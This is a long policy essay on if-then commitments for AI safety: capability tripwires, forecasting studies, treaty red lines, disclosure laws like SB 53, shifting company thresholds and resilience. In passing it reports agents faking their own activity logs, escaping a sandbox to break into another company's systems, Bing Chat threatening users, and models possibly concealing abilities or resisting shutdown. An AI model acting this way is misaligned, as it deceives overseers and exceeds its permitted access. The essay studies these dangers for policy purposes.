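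This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence will produce a common forecast, but an if-then commitment does not need one. If a catastrophe would cost 300 times as much as a precaution that reliably prevented it, the precaution is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above about 0.33 percent. The finding would not persuade Blake, but it would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, which is high enough to support the precaution, though still far below the worried group's estimate.

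A capability finding would also raise the sceptics' estimates of the risk almost as much as actual deaths would. The median sceptic would put the risk at 1 percent after the evaluators' finding, and at 1.3 percent if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. These sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but they did not need to see casualties before raising their estimates.

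These sceptics also differed from those in Karnofsky's 2024 argument. The median sceptic saw a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, slightly higher than the worried group's 88 percent. They doubted that such AI would want to harm people, that it could kill everyone, and that society would fail to respond. If a tripwire measured general ability, they would expect a model to reach it eventually and trigger safeguards they thought largely unnecessary. A tripwire for self-copying and avoiding shutdown suits them better, because it tests one of the points they dispute.

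People could disagree about even that tripwire. One sceptic thought that a model might only barely have the three abilities, and that the finding would prompt people to strengthen their defences. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that people who think dangerous AI is unlikely may expect a positive answer to be only technically true. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped, but that alone does not show that they could keep copying themselves and resist shutdown.

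The study was small, and several of its rankings could have been different with other participants. The organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, and the forecasts date from 2023, when models were much weaker. More importantly for Karnofsky's claim, the organisers asked what would change people's forecasts, not whether they would accept a rule. A similar study could give both groups a draft commitment and ask who would sign it.

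### Agreement between states

Governments have made some progress in identifying shared AI dangers. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes a declaration in which 29 signatories expressed special concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A later, more specific international statement recognised that a model able to give meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks. This is a rough "if" for an if-then commitment, but it has no agreed test and no required response.

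Chinese and Western scientists tried to be more definite when they met in Beijing in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks unaided, and deceiving developers or regulators about these dangers. Karnofsky cited the meeting as exploring ideas similar to his own.

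Some of these red lines could become tripwires fairly directly, since evaluators can test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. A tripwire for power-seeking is harder to set because it concerns what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. The scientists came from rival countries, but their agreement did not bind any government.

A conditional AI safety treaty would oblige states to stop or restrict development if evaluators found that a model was close to such a red line. In principle, a government that considered the danger remote could sign on the same reasoning as Karnofsky's sceptic, because it would expect never to have to stop.

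But agreeing to testing is a much bigger concession in a treaty between states. A company that doubts the danger can test its own models and keep the results to itself. A treaty needs some way for each country to check the others, which might mean admitting foreign inspectors to data centres or letting them test unreleased models. A government would therefore give up some secrecy from the first day, even if no model ever came near a red line. Governments that care most about staying ahead would also see a pause as a strategic loss, which puts them in the third row of the first table.

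Both sceptical and worried participants in the 2023 study were pessimistic about international cooperation. They estimated the chance that by 2030 the United States and China would both belong to an international organisation that promotes AI safety standards, has a budget above $20 million and understands existential risk. The median estimate was 15 percent among sceptics and 25 percent among worried participants. For an enforced international pause of at least six months, the figures were 3 and 5 percent respectively.

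A treaty would also need a rule for disagreement about the evidence. If every member had to approve a finding, one government could block the trigger. If a restriction began automatically and lasted until members agreed to lift it, a deadlock would leave it in place, as happened with the overall krill cap. Governments with leading AI companies would probably resist that default.

The Paris Call of November 2026 avoided these problems by setting no common risk limits. Its signatories could support safety in general without agreeing on what would count as a dangerous result or what anyone would have to do about one. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further on the response, but let each company choose its own threshold.

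### What experts gain from asking for less

Officials need only accept that companies know things the public does not to see why an expert would ask for disclosure. They don't have to believe a forecast of catastrophe, and the request is still reasonable if the danger never appears. Ball and Kokotajlo could therefore campaign together without either giving up a prediction, and a sceptical official could listen to Kokotajlo without endorsing "AI 2027".

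There is little direct evidence that this has made officials trust the experts more, but the study by Rosenberg and colleagues suggests which kinds of statement might. In that study, if three out of five prominent AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, the worried group's median forecast would fall to 6 percent, while the sceptics' would not change. By contrast, a finding by evaluators would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold. Each group also took more notice of people like its own members, so a warning from a few respected superforecasters might persuade sceptics more than another open letter from safety researchers.

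Naming a test in advance should also help, since the result could count against the expert's view, but only if the expert would change the forecast substantially in response. The worried group would lower its forecast only from about 25 to 23 percent if evaluators found no models by 2030 that could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. A sceptic could reasonably reply that these experts would claim success if evaluators found such models, but would barely lower their forecast if they didn't. The small change may be rational, because the forecast runs to 2100 and the capability could appear later, but it does little to show that evidence can count against the experts' view.

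Agreement on disclosure also postpones the harder negotiation over how to respond. Suppose a developer announces that its model has reached a major new capability, as Ball and Kokotajlo proposed. Sceptics can accept the announcement and still deny that the capability will lead to serious harm. The experts must then defend another forecast, about attackers, defences or the model's behaviour, with less time. If both sides had agreed on the response beforehand, the experts would only need to establish that the model has the capability.

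Agreeing on what a developer must do after a given test result is harder than agreeing to gather evidence, because the required action imposes specific burdens. A sceptic can support an audit just for the information it provides, but has to decide whether a given test result would justify withholding a product for six months. Kapoor, Narayanan and the "AI 2027" team said in 2025 that they were working together on measures to show which of their two predicted futures was arriving. If they agree on a measure, they will have a shared trigger for an if-then commitment, but will still have to negotiate what a developer must do when a model meets it.

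## Do they concede too much to the demand for observed harm?

Some of the people most worried about AI think agreements like these concede too much. In their view, offering to wait for evidence means accepting the sceptics' rule that governments should not act on a danger until it has caused observed harm. If-then commitments don't quite fit that description. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky wrote that even the most powerful models of 2024 were not yet capable enough to pose the catastrophic risks he described, and he still wanted developers to make commitments. His trigger was a capability, which can appear before anyone is hurt. But the critics have several arguments, and some also apply to capability triggers.

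### Who controls the evidence

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much proof before regulating makes the proof harder to get, partly because AI companies control so much of it. They were answering a varied group. Members of Congress had cited a lack of evidence in opposing SB 1047. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, saw too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify new rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. In 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani had written that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursued "highly committal" policies.

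Casper and colleagues described six biases in the evidence that officials see:

- Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.
- Researchers study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model insults a group openly, but its subtler associations are harder to detect.
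- A long run of success hides dangers that have no precedent.
- Most researchers come from a few countries. Western work on fairness concentrates on race and gender, and can miss divisions of caste, religion and language that matter in India.
- The field prizes performance. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 100 influential papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more attention to how well systems worked than to users' rights or ethics.
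- Companies employ or fund many of the researchers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

Industries have exploited such gaps before. In 1965, a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify "drastic action". Casper and colleagues printed both statements beside one from the 2024 letter against SB 1047, removed the words that identified the subject, and asked readers to guess which was which. They also quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped run its campaign of delay and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

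The guessing game shows that any industry can use the same words, but not that the words are wrong about AI. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI model that hasn't been built. The climate case is closer to AI, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it, and some fossil fuel companies had anticipated severe harm in internal reports. Both histories support forcing companies to reveal what they know more than they support acting on outsiders' forecasts.

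Casper and colleagues mostly asked for the former. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accepted that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they argued that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. If a compute threshold covers a harmless model, for example, its developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

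They proposed 15 goals for process regulation. The table compares them with SB 53, which California passed seven months later.

| Type of goal | What Casper and colleagues proposed | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems | Nothing |
| Documents from developers | Model registration, intended uses and basic facts, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring reports after release, security measures, computing power used, shutdown procedures | Basic facts, internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures |
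| Access to the documents | Redacted copies for the public and full ones for the authorities; courts may compare a company's documents with its rivals' | Redacted copies for the public |
| Other practices | Labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, incident reports | Whistleblower protection and incident reports, both narrow |

The proposal about courts is the most unusual, and none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues surveyed in February 2025 had adopted it. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the document could be used against them in a lawsuit. If the law requires the document, and a judge can compare it with a competitor's more careful one, a company benefits from looking for dangers and dealing with them.

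Casper and colleagues considered the objection that process rules would lead to stricter ones, and replied that this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded policymakers to act. That is a good answer from the public's point of view, but a company that expects the information to make it look bad still has a reason to oppose a process rule almost as strongly as a substantive one. This may be why business groups fought SB 53 even though it let developers choose their own safeguards.

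Bommasani and 19 co-authors restated the case for evidence-based policy in the journal *Science* in July 2025 and answered much of this criticism. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to block action. They also noted that fields differ in what they count as evidence. Health officials look for randomised trials, while economic officials accept theoretical forecasts alongside data, so a policy can rest on evidence without waiting for people to be harmed. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harm afterwards, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. Casper and colleagues had complained that the 2024 article did not disclose five authors' ties to companies, and the *Science* article listed such interests.

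The two groups now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since both want laws that produce evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also spoke well of if-then rules, which they said governments already use in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. But they left the link between evidence and action to future work, and neither group said how much evidence would justify a costly substantive rule.

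The argument that companies control the evidence counts heavily against a harm trigger, because a company can postpone the duty by hiding early accidents. It also weakens the case for a capability trigger if the developer runs the tests, as most now do, though outside testers with full access could largely fix that. For transparency-first laws, it is a reason for writing them more broadly than SB 53, not for rejecting them.

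### Thresholds that move

A second complaint is that people agree to act at a certain point, reach it, and then decide that the real danger lies further on. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short online post, checks for this by imagining the commitment a cautious person would have written in 2020, with a list of what models would have to do to trigger action. It argues that developers should honour that commitment now. Since models have done or nearly done everything on the list, it concludes that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place.

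Three of the examples hold up well against events in 2026:

| The imagined trigger from 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A model behaves in a way that looks deceptive or misaligned | OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, as METR and Redwood Research found |
| A model breaks out of containment in a toy example | The same agents escaped a real sandbox and broke into another company's systems |
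| A model shows some ability to act as an agent | METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours |

The writer conceded that on a further example, a test score, AI had technically fallen short, though narrowly enough to leave room for argument.

The premise is weak, because nobody is known to have made these commitments in 2020, and a sceptic could imagine a different list from that year on which no condition has yet been met. "Some ability to act as an agent" would also fail Karnofsky's tests for a tripwire, because software that books a restaurant has that ability and would not risk a catastrophe without special safeguards. The condition for ending the pause, agreement among safety researchers, is just as loose. They disagree about so much that the pause might never end. In practice, the proposal is close to an unconditional pause and needs the same defence.

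Thresholds that companies did write down are better evidence for the complaint. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard about a week before the standard took effect. It also deleted its threshold for AI that could replace entry-level researchers, two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The company gave arguments for each change, and some early thresholds were too vague to keep. But when a company changes its own commitment just before it would have to act on it, outsiders cannot tell whether it is fixing a mistake or avoiding the obligation.

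A policy could help separate the two by letting a developer loosen a threshold only for models it starts training at least a year later, or only after an outside reviewer has accepted the reasons. A law makes retreat even harder, because the threshold stays where it is until legislators vote to move it, just as the krill cap stayed in place while governments argued. But drafters can give up this advantage, as in the FRONTIER Act, which would let an official raise its computing and money thresholds, exempting more developers, but never lower them.

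Moving thresholds are a bigger problem for capability triggers than for harm triggers. A developer can redefine "significant help with a weapon" much more easily than a death toll, although it could still dispute whether its model caused the deaths.

### What the approach displaced

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, made a political objection in early 2026 in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that about three years earlier, people worried about AI had chosen between telling policymakers that AI was advancing too fast and asking for rules to slow it immediately, or asking for commitments that would take effect only if tests later showed danger. Habryka had favoured the first plan, but he estimated that around 60 percent of the field's talent and money went to the second, which he considered a huge waste. "If-then commitments are dead,"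 he wrote, because there were no clear capability tests to trigger them and no binding duties to act if they were triggered.

Karnofsky agreed that there was far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, and that some of the original hopes for company safety policies now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause, which had made no progress.

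They disagreed about how much effort had gone into the idea. Karnofsky replied that work on capability evaluations had begun before if-then commitments, had always attracted more resources, and was useful without them. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, estimated that only two or three of its staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining, while another commenter named 14 people there with earlier ties to the field. Habryka had suggested that most safety work at Anthropic revolved around its Responsible Scaling Policy, but he lowered this to perhaps 15 or 20 percent. Nobody in the exchange had counted systematically, so how much effort was diverted is still a guess.

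Karnofsky argued that a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at about the point where Anthropic's first policy implied stopping, because the models of 2023 posed almost no catastrophic risk and researchers would have lost the chance to study more capable ones. Habryka answered that he had never expected a sudden pause in 2023. He would ideally have halted progress at roughly the level he expected models to reach in early 2027, but he thought governments needed to start slowing development much earlier to be able to stop by then. The measures he had in mind were liability for harm, taxes on AI chips and moratoriums on new data centres.

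The two men also disagreed about the legislative record. Habryka said he had seen no movement at all on if-then rules in state or federal law, and more appetite for direct regulation. He cited the liability provisions of SB 1047 and proposals by Senator Bernie Sanders and others to halt data centre construction. Karnofsky said that SB 53 and the European Code of Practice both had significant elements of company safety policies. Habryka counted the EU's AI Act as direct regulation because its duties apply as soon as it takes effect.

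Europe's rules support both of them. The AI Act's duties usually begin at a compute threshold, without any finding of danger, but the Code adds a conditional promise that resembles a company safety policy. Neither the Code nor SB 53 names a capability and the safeguards it requires. Nothing Washington has adopted since, including the June executive order, does so either. If an if-then law strictly has to name both, Habryka was right in early 2026 and still is.

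His alternative has achieved little more, though. SB 1047 got further than any if-then law, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. It is also an awkward example of direct regulation, since much of it required developers to write safety plans and follow them. Karnofsky thought a fair comparison would be between two narrow demands, such as an explicit slowdown and laws based on company policies. On that comparison, laws based on company policies have done better, if weak laws count.

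Habryka's last recommendation was to tell policymakers plainly that AI might cause human extinction. He reported that almost every policymaker he had seen think seriously about the subject concluded that preventing superintelligence was the top priority. But those who agree to think seriously about it may already be inclined to worry. The sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues spent eight weeks on the question and barely changed their estimates. They were mostly forecasters rather than politicians, though, and a resignation letter about extinction did help to revive the Senate talks for a few weeks in 2026. Direct warnings can evidently get attention, but they have not yet produced a law either.

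Habryka had a more concrete complaint, which was that he thought Anthropic's promises had led people to choose worse strategies. When people told him that America had to build powerful AI before China, he used to answer that China would steal the model weights. They replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft, so preventing it must be possible. Karnofsky allowed that some people had probably relied on the company's promises when making decisions, but he was surprised by how few specific cases anyone had given.

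Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had long defended the original policy, conceded in the same discussion that its theory of change had always depended heavily on regulation, which was now extremely unlikely to follow, so people should put less weight on it. If he is right, the objection counts against the use of capability triggers as a political strategy since 2023. It has little bearing on whether a capability trigger would work if a legislature enacted one, and it doesn't apply to harm triggers, which few people worried about catastrophe ever campaigned for.

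### Dangers without a usable warning

Casper and colleagues used the space shuttle Challenger to show how a good record can mislead. It had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, and they thought this record had helped lead people to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on every launch would still complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time.

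Challenger's engineers had technical reasons to worry before anyone died, but the people in charge gave too much weight to the absence of accidents. That is an argument against waiting for harm. A rule that grounded the shuttle when an inspection found a certain defect would have been a kind of capability trigger, and it might have saved the crew.

Capability triggers are harder to rely on when no test would reveal the danger in time. An ability might emerge suddenly between two tests, or a model might conceal it. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years of 2025, and to become capable enough to invalidate calculations that assume slower progress. If the loop began inside a company and ran quickly, the evidence might not appear until the danger was already present.

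Supporters of conditional pauses knew they were betting on getting a warning before a catastrophe. In a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, one of them explained an estimate that very good policies of this kind could reduce the risk tenfold. The figure reflected the chance of getting clear evidence of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe, and assumed that companies and governments implemented the policies very well. A tenfold reduction requires timely warning of at least 90 percent of the risk.

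Even that hopeful estimate is not good enough for everyone. In the simple model of precaution used earlier, a 10 percent miss rate was already slightly too high for someone who saw a 10 percent chance of danger. Someone who thinks half the danger would come without warning has a far stronger reason to act now.

This is the most serious of the arguments against capability triggers, because better tests and honest testers would not fully resolve it. But if a danger gives no warning, it is also hard to know which precautions would work, so people who make this argument have to rely on measures that help against many threats, such as protecting model weights, or on slowing development in general. An if-then policy can include such broad protective measures and still keep its triggers. Slowing development in general requires people to accept the forecast of danger, which brings back the dispute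 that evidence triggers were meant to avoid.

### The charge that these designs favour speculation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object from the other side. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quoted, they called estimating the probability of a catastrophe from general AI "not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate the prediction, and argued against acting on such estimates.

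An if-then commitment doesn't require anyone to put a probability on the capability arriving, but this criticism still applies to choosing the tripwire. Karnofsky's rule compares the cost of safeguards with the expected damage from a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a model's benefits against expected catastrophic harm. Both require the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

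They are also sceptical of test results. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, checked it internally. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. For similar reasons, a model's score on a weapons test could lead officials to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

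Officials who refuse to estimate the risk still make a judgement about it, however, because a government that waits is acting as if the danger were improbable or the trigger reliable. Officials can also make part of the estimate firmer. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could estimate the cost of a described disaster even if they disagreed about its likelihood. This would narrow the argument about cost but leave the probability as uncertain as before.

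Kapoor and Narayanan's later position is more moderate than a demand for observed harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they said that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification. They judged how extraordinary an intervention is by how much it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic processes. A capability trigger that stops a release does the first two. But they placed testing models before release low on the scale, and they thought it could give defenders time to prepare.

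Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that strict controls would last, because they expected rivals to match the best models within months. Inspectors can enforce limits on nuclear weapons partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. A government determined to keep a capability scarce would therefore have to go on adding restrictions on open models, paid access and perhaps what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan recalled that American officials once tried to limit encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

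### Resilience instead of restriction

Their alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Automated tools have long searched for software flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone could download many of them. Defenders used them too, with better access to the systems they were protecting, and software became safer. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These steps also help against attackers who don't use AI models.

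Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that earlier transitions were rough. For a time, teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites, and the two thought government action might have reduced the damage. Schools, hospitals and power grids are similarly exposed now. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments have neglected their resilience because improving it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to find the money, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Companies neglect resilience too. Mengesha notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that their policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about coordinating a response if prevention fails. A company that invests in the response pays for a benefit that everyone shares.

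Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called resilience the most neglected defence in November, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. Some money is arriving. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to make society more resilient to AI, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

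Resilience, like early access for defenders, works best against hacking. Screening DNA orders would make a biological attack harder, but a single failure could still be catastrophic. Loss of control is the hardest case, because a society would have to recover while AI systems might be working against the recovery. If rivals need several months to match a restricted model, the restriction may give defenders a head start when they most need one. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that restricting access might help in the short run.

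Their objection therefore applies strongly to long-lasting controls on who may have a capability, but only weakly to tests, disclosure and brief delays. Kapoor and colleagues are themselves building early warnings. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan regular trials in which AI agents attempt open-ended research. In the first trial, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues published this result on 10 November, the day Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Both findings can be true, because Anthropic relied on expected progress across a whole company, while the reviewers judged what current agents could do. But a law would have to specify which kind of evidence counts.

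A government could also write an if-then rule that puts the duty on itself. For example, the rule could require it to release money already set aside for repairs if tests showed that models could reliably break into hospital software. No company would have to withhold a product, and even a false alarm would make hospitals safer. Legislators would still need a different response for dangers that nobody knows how to fix.
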